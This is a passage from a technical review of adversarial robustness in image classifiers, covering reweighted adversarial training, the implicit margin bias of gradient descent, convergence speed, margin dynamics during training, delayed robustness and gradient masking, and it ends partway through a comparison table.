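| Training | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, PGD | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.58% | 47.92% | 54.45% | 51.90% |
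| GAIRAT | 54.91% | 32.89% | 57.09% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | 55.25% | 44.22% | 58.86% | 47.10% |

Both methods look better than ordinary adversarial training under 100-step PGD but worse under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the accuracy of the WideResNet trained with GAIRAT to 51.97 per cent, lower than PGD did. This is a common sign that the gradients are misleading.

Fakorede and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they give almost no weight to the less vulnerable images. Their version sets a minimum weight for every image and also takes account of how much the attack changes the network's predictions. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD to 56.42 per cent, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.21 per cent, hardly different from ordinary adversarial training. Their reweighting worked better with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between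 a network's predictions for clean and perturbed images. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.32 to 51.03 per cent, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 points. Reweighting can therefore improve robustness modestly, but much of the gain measured with PGD does not hold under AutoAttack.

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that GAIRAT's extreme weights left networks vulnerable to attacks not used in training. It proposed reweighting the different adversarial versions of each image without favouring one image over another. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reported that a loss comparing each class with all the others widens logit gaps more effectively than weighted cross-entropy, without making the gradients steeper.

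The newest evidence casts doubt on whether images near the boundary need special treatment. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), changing the perturbation strength for correctly classified images near the boundary had little effect on a network's final robustness, but weakening the perturbations for images further away seriously harmed it. The images that GAIRAT nearly discards seem to be the ones that adversarial training needs most. This gives some support to Rozsa and colleagues' view that images a network already classifies comfortably should still contribute to training, although the benefit in these experiments came from perturbing them at full strength, which BANG never did.

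## Later theories of slow or misdirected training

Evolutionary stalling predicts that a boundary slows down once it has passed the training images, and stays close to them. For linear classifiers, however, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss keeps turning the boundary towards the one with the largest possible margin, even though the loss has no margin term. Any theory that attributes adversarial examples to training therefore has to explain why this process doesn't protect deep networks. Some theories propose that it is too slow, and others that it leads to the wrong boundary.

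### Why the margin keeps growing

Take a linear classifier with no bias term, so that its score for an image $x$ is $w \cdot x$. Reverse the sign of every image in the second class, so that a positive score is always correct. The exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the scores are large, is then

$$\sum_n e^{-w \cdot x_n}.$$

If the classes are separable, making $w$ longer can always reduce this loss further, so training never reaches a minimum and the weights grow without limit. The boundary depends only on the direction of $w$.

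Each training step adds every image to $w$, multiplied by $e^{-w \cdot x_n}$. Suppose two images have scores of 2 and 3. The first pulls 2.7 times as hard as the second. When the weights are ten times as long, the scores are 20 and 30. Both pulls are now minute, but the first is about 22,000 times as strong. In the end, only the images nearest the boundary affect its direction, and $w$ approaches a weighted sum of them, as in an SVM. Soudry and colleagues' theorem gives the weights after $t$ steps as

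$$w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that gives every image a score of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, so the first term eventually swamps it.

Rozsa and colleagues blamed small margins on the fact that an image contributes less to the weight updates as the network becomes more confident in classifying it correctly. In a linear model, this same effect produces large margins. The margin depends on the relative sizes of the images' contributions, and BANG reduces the differences between them by boosting the most confident images most.

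The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* uses the theorem to explain why linear classifiers do well on new data. Many boundaries fit the training set, and gradient descent tends to find one with a large margin.

### How slowly it grows

In the worked example of boundary tilting, the images were at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the weight on the second coordinate never changed. Let that weight start at 5 and the first weight at 0. With the exponential loss averaged over the two images and a step size of 1, the first weight grows roughly as $\ln t$. The tilt therefore corrects itself, but very slowly:

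| Training steps | Loss | Tilt | Margin (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 47° | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 36° | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 20° | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 10° | 0.98 |

The tangent of the tilt is $5/\ln t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in general, the shortfall in the margin shrinks as $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks as $1/t$. Someone who used only the loss to decide when to stop training would therefore stop long before the boundary had settled.

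Part of the delay comes from using a fixed step size while the gradients shrink. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that increasing the step size during training can improve the rate to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$ for linear models with exponential loss. Leaving constants aside, that reduces the shortfall after a million steps from about 0.07 to 0.014. They also proved that gradient descent doesn't converge to the largest margin if the loss fades too gradually as the score rises.

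Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Their theory explains both changes, because the boundary improves as training continues, but the weight vectors also grow longer, which raises the loss on every image that is still misclassified. But they didn't attack the network, and better accuracy doesn't imply a larger margin in pixel space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also became more accurate late in training but much less robust.

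### A bias term that misdirects the boundary

Most classifiers have a bias $b$, which shifts every score by the same amount. Training treats it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Gradient descent then favours a small value of $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas an SVM minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone. Soudry and colleagues noted that the resulting decision boundaries differ, and Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) proved in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that the difference can be large.

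Their theorem concerns data in a low-dimensional affine subspace, which is a flat surface that need not pass through the origin. Along each direction $r_k$ at right angles to this surface, every training point has the same coordinate $\Delta_k$, whatever its class. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible margin and $B$ the learned bias, with the weights scaled so that the smallest difference in score between points of opposite classes is 2. The margin that gradient descent reaches is then at most

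$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}.$$

If the best margin is 1, the bias is 1 and the squared offsets $\Delta_k^2$ add up to 99, the bound is $1/\sqrt{1 + 99}$, or 0.1. Training longer wouldn't help, because gradient descent converges to this boundary.

In the proof, the margin is lost to weights on coordinates that have the same value for every point. Such a weight shifts all the scores equally, just as the bias does. The smallest-norm way to produce a given shift is to spread it over the bias and all the shared coordinates, so coordinate $k$ gets the weight $B\Delta_k$. These weights do nothing to separate the classes, but they make the score change steeply in directions an attacker can use, so the boundary is tilted even without mislabelled images.

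Nar and colleagues infer that margins are likely to be worse when the data have fewer dimensions, because more offsets then enter the sum. That doesn't follow, since the bias also depends on the offsets. Suppose there is one point from each class, at 99 and 101 on the axis that distinguishes them, and $S$ is the sum of their squared offsets. Minimising $\|w\|^2 + b^2$ then gives a bias of $-100/(1 + S)$. The margin is 0.02 when $S = 1$, 0.1 when $S = 99$, as above, and 0.71 when $S = 9{,}999$.

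The margin shrinks in this example because the points are far from the origin compared with the distance between the classes. Subtracting the average point from both, a common preprocessing step, puts them at $-1$ and $1$ with no offsets and restores the full margin.

Nar and colleagues apply the theorem to the features in the last hidden layer. Features inside a network are harder to centre because ReLU outputs are never negative. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient descent and momentum, its 84 features varied in only two dimensions. With batch normalisation, or with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, about 20 dimensions captured nearly all the variance.

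The theorem requires offsets as well as low dimension, though. Features on a line through the origin have no offsets, so the theorem gives them no penalty. A small margin among the features also doesn't determine how far an image is from the boundary in pixels, because that distance depends on how steeply the earlier layers respond to the image as well.

### Training on differences between images

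Nar and colleagues' remedy, differential training, compares pairs of points. For a linear classifier, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \ln\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_i - y_j)}\right),$$

where $x_i$ comes from one class and $y_j$ from the other. Subtraction removes every shared coordinate, so the weights never acquire a component along it. They proved that $w$ converges to the SVM's direction, after which the bias can be set halfway between the closest scores of the two classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and therefore 25 million pairs for any two classes, but in their experiments a few per cent of the pairs were enough.

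When they applied the same loss to the features of a deep network, it failed to produce a large margin in pixel space. They explain that the loss does nothing to stop the earlier layers from becoming steep. A squared loss worked better:

$$\sum_{i,j} \big(w \cdot \phi(x_i) - w \cdot \phi(y_j) - 1\big)^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features for $x$. This loss is lowest when the scores differ by exactly 1 and increases when they differ by more, so stretching the features indefinitely does not reduce it.

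They tested it on CIFAR-10 planes and horses. Both networks classified every training image correctly, and test accuracy was 93.65 per cent with cross-entropy and 94.65 per cent with differential training. PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small perturbations, but for most images it could fool the differentially trained network only with large ones. The advantage also held on test images and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

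This is better evidence than there was for BANG, because both attacks are iterative and scores about 1 apart are unlikely to make the gradient vanish. A gradient-free attack would still have been a useful check. The result is weaker evidence for the theorem. The loss recommended on the basis of the linear theory had failed, and the one that succeeded changed two things at once, comparing pairs and replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared one. The squared loss may account for most of the improvement. Training a third network with a squared loss on single images would have helped separate the two effects.

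### Directions that training learns too slowly

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, return to slow training as the cause. The details and figures below come from the first version, released in 2024. They call directions in which images vary a lot "on-manifold" and directions in which images vary little "off-manifold". If the classes overlap in the on-manifold directions, a classifier can separate them only by using the off-manifold ones, which gradient descent learns slowly.

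Training is slow in low-variance directions because the same step size applies in every direction. The loss curves in proportion to the variance of the data, so it is steep in high-variance directions and almost flat in low-variance ones. A step size small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the flat ones. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the data spread ten times as far in one direction as in the other. The best step size for the high-variance direction corrects the weight there in one step. In the low-variance direction, each step removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error, so reducing the error tenfold takes 229 steps. If the data spread 100 times as far, it takes about 23,000.

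Haldar and colleagues derived the same scaling for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. The number of steps grows with

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{high}}}{\sigma_{\text{low}}}\right)^2,$$

the squared ratio of the spreads, so a ratio of 10 means 100 times as many steps. Strictly, their proof shows that this many steps are enough, not that fewer would fail, but the quadratic example shows that the delay is real.

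Training can look finished long before then. Suppose that the first class lies along a horizontal line at height 1, from $-2$ to 10, and the second along a line at height $-1$, from $-10$ to 2. Between $-2$ and 2 only the height distinguishes them, and the best boundary is horizontal, with a margin of 1. A classifier with no bias separates all the data once its vertical weight is more than twice its horizontal one:

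| Vertical weight ÷ horizontal weight | Training accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.98 |

A low loss can also be misleading. If 2 per cent of the images are in the overlap and the network guesses on them, its average loss can be as low as $0.02 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.014. Haldar and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence. If the classes don't overlap, the high-variance directions are enough to separate them and the problem doesn't arise.

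According to the theory, adversarial training works because perturbing the images spreads them out in the low-variance directions. If the spread there rises from a tenth to half of the spread elsewhere, the slowdown falls from a factor of 100 to 4.

Tanay and Griffin argue that weight on low-variance directions makes a classifier vulnerable, whereas in this example the classifier is vulnerable because it puts too little weight on such a direction. The two accounts are compatible, but only because the table assumes that the classes are 2 apart in height. If they were 0.02 apart, the margin could never exceed 0.01 without losing accuracy where the classes overlap, however long training lasted. Slow learning can therefore explain small margins in photographs only if their classes are well separated in directions where the images hardly vary, which nobody has established.

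### Robustness from longer training

If slow convergence is the cause, standard training should produce robust networks when it runs for long enough, or when the optimiser adapts to the curvature. Newton's method does the latter by dividing each step by the curvature in its direction. That is too expensive for most networks, so Haldar and colleagues combined Adam with KFAC, a cheaper approximation. They trained small convolutional networks on unperturbed images and attacked them with PGD throughout:

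| Dataset | Optimiser | Epochs | $\ell_\infty$ limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 4,000 | 8/255 | about 60% |

On the first two datasets, the training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs and clean accuracy barely changed afterwards, but robust accuracy kept rising. It rose faster with KFAC, as the theory predicts.

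The CIFAR-10 figure is extraordinary. Undefended networks normally score 0 per cent at this limit, and ordinary adversarial training usually gives only about 50.

There are good reasons to doubt this claim. Haldar and colleagues set the attack to take steps of 2/255, and only as many as would fit within the limit. With a limit of 8/255, the attack took four steps from a single starting point, so a pixel value could reach the edge of the allowed region only if all four steps moved it in the same direction.

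Gradient masking is also likely, because networks become extremely confident when training continues for thousands of epochs at near-zero loss. Adam may make this worse. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it can keep widening the logit gaps when plain gradient descent would have almost stopped. With masking, as with real robustness, accuracy under PGD would climb while the loss and clean accuracy stayed flat, and it would climb sooner with a faster optimiser.

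Nobody appears to have published a re-test of these networks with AutoAttack, and the 2026 version still contains the claim that extended training considerably improves robustness. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack, or using a better version of PGD, would be a first check that takes little compute. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes a variant of AutoAttack's PGD that takes little compute and is almost as effective as the compute-heavy one.

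Masking can also arise unintentionally. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small trainable network in front of a frozen classifier and trained the combination at a low learning rate for an epoch or less. The combined model kept the classifier's accuracy and was unusually resistant to gradient attacks, including two from AutoAttack. They traced this resistance to masking, although every part of the model was differentiable. Boytsov (2025) reports that a randomised ensemble of such models had 90.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, but 18.2 per cent under an attack designed for the ensemble.

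Haldar and colleagues found no gain from longer training in networks with batch normalisation. They attribute this to a different implicit bias, towards putting all the training images at the same distance from the boundary instead of maximising the smallest distance. Another possible explanation is that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on features that are useful but easy to perturb, and Benz (2021) presents evidence for this in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. Because batch normalisation rescales the activations, it may also keep the logits from growing large enough to mask the gradient, in which case the networks without it only seemed more robust.

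### The margin that deep networks maximise

The linear theorem has a counterpart for deep networks, but it concerns a different margin. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$, as in a simple ReLU network. Once such a network classifies all its training images correctly, gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps moves its weights $\theta$ towards a solution of

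$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, f_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every image } i,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $f_\theta$ is the network's output. More exactly, it approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the best one. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to nearly homogeneous networks, a class that covers many common designs.

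Training thus increases the score relative to the size of the weights. In a linear classifier, the score divided by the length of the weight vector is the distance to the boundary, so training also increases that distance. In a deep network, this ratio and the distance are different quantities, and the solution with the smallest weights can have a boundary very close to the data.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length $\sqrt{d}$, and each of the two classes contains roughly half of them. A network with a separate hidden unit for each cluster can be robust, but they proved that gradient descent from small initial weights finds a network in which each hidden unit responds to an average of all the centres in its class.

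With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, each centre has length 100, and centres of opposite classes are 141 apart. A boundary halfway between them would be about 71 from each. An attacker can reach the averaging network's boundary from one centre by subtracting 1 per cent of each of the 50 centres in its own class and adding 1 per cent of each of the 50 in the other. This perturbation has a length of only 10. Each feature changes very little, but the hidden units add up all the changes. A network with one unit per cluster could use thresholds to filter them out. In general, averaging gives a margin of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a margin of order $\sqrt{d}$ is possible.

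Li and colleagues also proved that training on cluster labels instead of the two class labels restores the larger margin, and their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support this. This would explain why Sanyal and colleagues' network became less vulnerable when they trained it on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100. The theory doesn't require mislabelled images or training that stops early, so it avoids difficulties that affect the overfitting and stalling accounts. But real classes don't consist of clusters at right angles, and it is unknown how much of the vulnerability of large networks comes from averaging.

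Gradient descent does not always favour fragile solutions. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that shallow networks with a polynomial version of the ReLU learn robust boundaries on clustered data. The bias towards fragile solutions therefore depends on the architecture as well as on gradient descent.

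Smorodinsky and colleagues asked how long training takes to reach a good boundary when its bias favours one. They studied a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. Gradient descent converges to it, but from almost every starting point the margin's shortfall from 1 shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. This is because the boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant set by the initial weights, while its denominator grows like $\ln t$. With the usual initial biases of zero, the boundary starts at 0, but it moves away if the initial weights are unequal and takes a very long time to return.

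In more than 10 per cent of the successful runs, the numerator was at least 1. If it is exactly 1, coming within 0.01 of the best margin requires a denominator of 100, which by the update rules takes something like $10^{43}$ steps at a step size of 1. But the margin is already about 0.93 after a million such steps, so the slow part is the last few per cent. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for margins that are a tiny fraction of the distance between images. Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but their example doesn't show that slowness alone would leave margins that small.

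### Adam's different bias

These results all concern gradient descent, and other optimisers can increase a different margin. Soudry and colleagues found that on a simple two-dimensional dataset Adam did not converge to the boundary with the largest Euclidean margin. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that, in linear logistic regression, Adam maximises the smallest score relative to the largest single weight. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, also maximises this ratio.

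This is called the $\ell_\infty$ margin, but here the norm applies to the weights. Resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks depends instead on the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose two images are $x$ and $-x$, where the first entry of $x$ is 1 and the other 99 are 0.05. A classifier that used only the first entry could tolerate a change of just under 1 in every pixel. Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to $x$, which puts the boundary 0.21 away in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Sign gradient descent makes all the weights equal, and the distance falls to 0.06.

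Whether Adam behaves this way in practice depends on the training settings. An earlier proof showed that it favours the Euclidean margin, but only when the small constant added to its formula for numerical stability outweighs the gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes the objection that this constant is usually negligible during training. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), the learning-rate schedule matters too. If the $\ell_\infty$ bias carries over to deep networks, Adam should have worked against the robustness that Haldar and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, which is another reason to re-test their result.

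## Whether boundaries stop moving during training

If evolutionary stalling is right, the boundary should move towards a misclassified training image, pass it and stop, so the image's margin grows a little and then levels off. Soudry and colleagues' theorem suggests instead that the margin keeps growing, but each gain takes much longer than the last. Theories of misdirected training also allow margins to shrink while accuracy improves. To choose between these accounts, researchers have to measure margins throughout training.

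### Margins that shrink

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary after every epoch. They measured it for 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images, in both the $\ell_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They show results for the first 40 epochs of a convolutional network on FashionMNIST, and for a fully connected network on MNIST. They report the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but leave those figures to a later version.

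The average distance was tiny before training and jumped after the first epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, and was still falling when accuracy had almost stopped changing. On MNIST, where the error was close to zero within a few epochs, the fall was small but visible.

A boundary that had merely stopped would have left the distance constant. These boundaries kept moving, and in the wrong direction.

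Overfitting doesn't explain the fall well either, because margins shrank while test error was still improving, and they were about the same for training and test images. But this argument only addresses overfitting as measured by accuracy, not the kind Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, in which accuracy improves while the loss on test images rises.

To test whether the networks were too small to combine high accuracy with large margins, Mickisch and colleagues trained the same architectures adversarially, replacing half of each batch with PGD images. On FashionMNIST, margins jumped after the first epoch and then stayed fairly high, with a slight decline later. On MNIST, they rose slightly, and the average $\ell_2$ margin was nearly twice that of the standard network. The MNIST result is stronger evidence against a lack of capacity, because that network's error on clean images was also close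 to zero.

Part of the fall in the average margin comes from adding newly correct images to the average. Suppose 80 images are correctly classified with a margin of 1, and the boundary then moves so that ten more are correctly classified with a margin of 0.1. The average for correctly classified images drops from 1 to 0.9, although no image has lost any margin. Mickisch and colleagues recognised this, but concluded from the full distributions that it couldn't account for the whole trend.

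DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, and the paper recommends checking the results with other attacks. The measured margins also likely contain an error, because the paper describes DeepFool as linearising the class probabilities, which flatten out when a network is confident. With two classes and a logit gap of $g$, this makes the first step $\sinh(g)/g$ times as long as the step computed from logits, or about 15 times as long at a gap of 5. If the code follows this description, it overstated margins most in the late, confident epochs, and the true fall was probably steeper than the measured one.

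*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports a similar pattern for corrupted images rather than adversarial ones. In a ResNet-18, shallow-layer features were most stable under corruption early in training, and standard training did not preserve that stability.

### How other images move the boundary

Rozsa and colleagues' account concentrates on the pull that an image exerts on the boundary beside it. But all images share the same weights, so an update that corrects one image also moves the boundary near others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for this movement. Let $\hat{x}$ be the boundary point nearest to an image, $g$ the correct class's logit minus its highest rival's, and $\theta'$ the rate at which training is changing the weights. The margin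 then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x\, g(\hat{x})\|}.$$

(For $\ell_\infty$ margins, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.) If an update changes the gap at $\hat{x}$ from 0 to 0.1 and the gradient there has length 5, the boundary moves about 0.02 farther from the image, or the same distance closer if the gap falls by 0.1 instead. The image's own loss affects the result only through $\theta'$, which depends on the whole batch, so an image with almost no loss can still gain or lose margin because of the other images.

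Xu and colleagues measured these speeds on CIFAR-10 during adversarial training. They ran a single update on each of two partly trained ResNet-18s, one with 0 per cent robust accuracy and one with 42 per cent. The boundary moved towards some of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 (28.8 per cent of them in the first network and 29.4 per cent in the second), even though the update was computed on those images.

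A single update is limited evidence about a whole training run, and standard training may behave differently. Still, the result suggests a modified form of stalling, in which confidently classified images contribute so little to the updates that almost nothing keeps the boundary from moving towards them. In adversarial training, perturbed copies of these images produce a substantial loss and so restore their contribution. This would explain why adversarial training largely prevented the shrinkage that Mickisch and colleagues saw.

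### Margins that grow

Other networks showed the opposite pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs. For each combination of network and dataset, they used DeepFool to perturb 100 test images and divided each perturbation's length by the image's. Between the epoch when training error effectively reached zero and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252, or 2.5 per cent of the image's length. The mean rise was 0.2452, so a few networks gained far more than the rest. Most of the total rise came after the networks had fitted their training data, when the stalling explanation predicts the least movement.

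They connect the improvement with neural collapse. Late in training, the last hidden layer's features for each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out until they are equally far apart. This gives the classes a wide margin in feature space but, as with Nar and colleagues' features, doesn't guarantee a wide margin in pixel space.

The training recipe may matter as much as the length of training. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay, which discourages steep responses, and twice cut the learning rate tenfold during each run. Some of the gain may come from those cuts.

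Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied how quickly such growth happens. They tracked the normalised margin, which is the lowest score of any training image divided by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\theta$ contains all the weights and $L$ is the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies both the score and $\|\theta\|^L$ by 8, so rescaling the weights doesn't change the ratio. They proved that once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this ratio never decreases.

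In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiments, the margin kept growing at a constant learning rate but was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. The margin therefore still had plenty of room to grow, and the fading gradient had slowed its growth, much as the stalled-training explanation predicts. BANG also amplified fading gradients, but it changed how much each image contributed to the update, whereas Lyu and Li's schedule enlarged the whole update.

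The normalised margin, divided by a constant that depends on the architecture, gives only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in pixel space. But Lyu and Li reported noticeable gains in $\ell_2$ robustness on both training and test images.

### Robustness that appears late

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports that networks can start to resist adversarial examples long after they have fitted their training data. This "delayed robustness" resembles grokking, which usually means that a network starts to do well on test data after a similar delay. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps, when its test accuracy had already levelled off. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack almost equalled its clean accuracy. Delayed robustness also appeared in other image classifiers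 and a small language model.

Their explanation concerns the borders between a network's linear regions. A ReLU network applies one linear formula within each region, and the formula changes wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. These borders are different from the decision boundary. Take a network with one input and the output

$$g(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 3) - 2,$$

whose sign gives the class. Its region borders are at 0 and 3, where the slope changes. Its decision boundary is at 2, where the output is zero. Moving from 2.9 to 3.1 crosses a border without changing the label, and moving from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the label without crossing a border.

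To count the borders near an image, Humayun and colleagues step a short distance forwards and backwards along 25 random perpendicular directions. They then count the hidden units that are on at some of these points and off at others. This count, the local complexity, usually fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its data, and then fell again. During the second fall, borders moved away from the images and gathered around the decision boundary. Robustness to PGD appeared during this movement, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration.

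An image can have fewer region borders nearby without having a larger margin. FGSM easily fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression, a linear classifier with no region borders. A flat region around an image can also be narrow, because the output can stay almost constant near the image and then drop sharply at a decision boundary that has not moved.

Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training data made robustness appear earlier, while randomly labelled data delayed it. Strong weight decay also delayed it on MNIST, but its effect on CIFAR-10 was inconsistent.

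Batch normalisation prevented delayed robustness or postponed it considerably. Before a unit's learned shift is applied, its border lies where $w \cdot v = \mu$, and the distance from an input $v$ to the border is $|w \cdot v - \mu|/\|w\|$. The average squared distance is smallest when $\mu$ is the mean of $w \cdot v$, which is the value batch normalisation subtracts, so batch normalisation tends to keep borders close to the data. This agrees with the damage to robustness that Galloway and colleagues measured, but Papyan and colleagues' networks gained margin late in training despite batch normalisation. Perhaps those gains were too small to raise accuracy under PGD at a fixed limit.

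### Does late robustness survive stronger attacks?

The ResNet-18 result is suspiciously good. The smallest PGD limit that Humayun and colleagues used was 0.03, close to the standard 8/255, at which the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench is still 18 percentage points less accurate under attack than on clean images. Their attack on CIFAR-10 took only ten steps of 0.0156, which add up to 0.156, so from the original image it couldn't reach the edge of their two largest limits, 0.16 and 0.20. They trained with Adam, without batch normalisation or weight decay, and continued long after the network had fitted its data. Gradient masking is a concern here, as it was in Haldar and colleagues' long runs.

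Humayun and colleagues ran AutoAttack in a setting where test accuracy also rose late, and robustness increased there too. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller check, which used AutoAttack to rule out gradient masking and included the gradient-free Square Attack for the image classifiers. Delayed robustness still appeared in a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two vision transformers.

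However, the perturbations were very small. For the ResNet-18 and the transformers, the limit was 0.0025, less than one of the 255 steps in a colour value and about a twelfth of the standard CIFAR-10 limit. On MNIST it was 0.03, a tenth of the limit Shafahi and colleagues used. The tests also shortened AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks to ten steps, with five restarts. So some late robustness is probably real, but these tests don't confirm the near-complete robustness that Humayun and colleagues reported at much larger limits.

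Fahradyan and colleagues attribute region migration to massive activations, a few hidden values that grow far larger than the rest. These values reached about 15,000 in the ResNet-18. A unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8, no bias, and inputs 1 and −0.7 has a total input of 0.04, so a slight change can switch it off. If the first input grows to 100, the total is 59.44, and no small change by the attacker can switch the unit off. One huge value can keep many units away from their switching points this way.

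To test the causal claim, they set the largest activations to zero in trained networks and counted how often an attack left the prediction unchanged:

| Network | Change | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Four largest set to zero | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Four random ones set to zero | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
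| Small language model | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Four largest set to zero | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Four random ones set to zero | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |

Removing the massive activations moved region borders back towards the data and made predictions easier to change. It also lowered clean accuracy, severely in the language model, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the network. Removing random activations is a poor control because it hardly disturbs anything. A better control would be a different change that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount.

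Delayed robustness also isn't universal, despite the title of the 2024 paper. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), which includes all three of that paper's authors, trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 declined during training with weight decay alone, but improved with a penalty on the size of the logits' gradients with respect to the pixels. Training used a squared-error loss, so a vanishing cross-entropy gradient can't explain the difference.

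The penalty acts directly on the denominator of the margin formula. Walker and colleagues trained a small network without the penalty to separate handwritten 0s from 1s, and the gradient became longer as training continued.

They also produced delayed robustness in an artificial task with 40,000 inputs, where only the first two determine the label and the rest are weak noise. With weight decay, the network first learned the rule and only later became insensitive to Gaussian changes in the irrelevant inputs. As with BANG's noise test, gradient masking can't explain this. The gradients grew early in training, and the network became robust once weight decay began to shrink them.

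### Comparing the histories

| Study | Training | Measurement | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickisch and colleagues | 40 epochs on FashionMNIST | DeepFool distance | Margins shrink |
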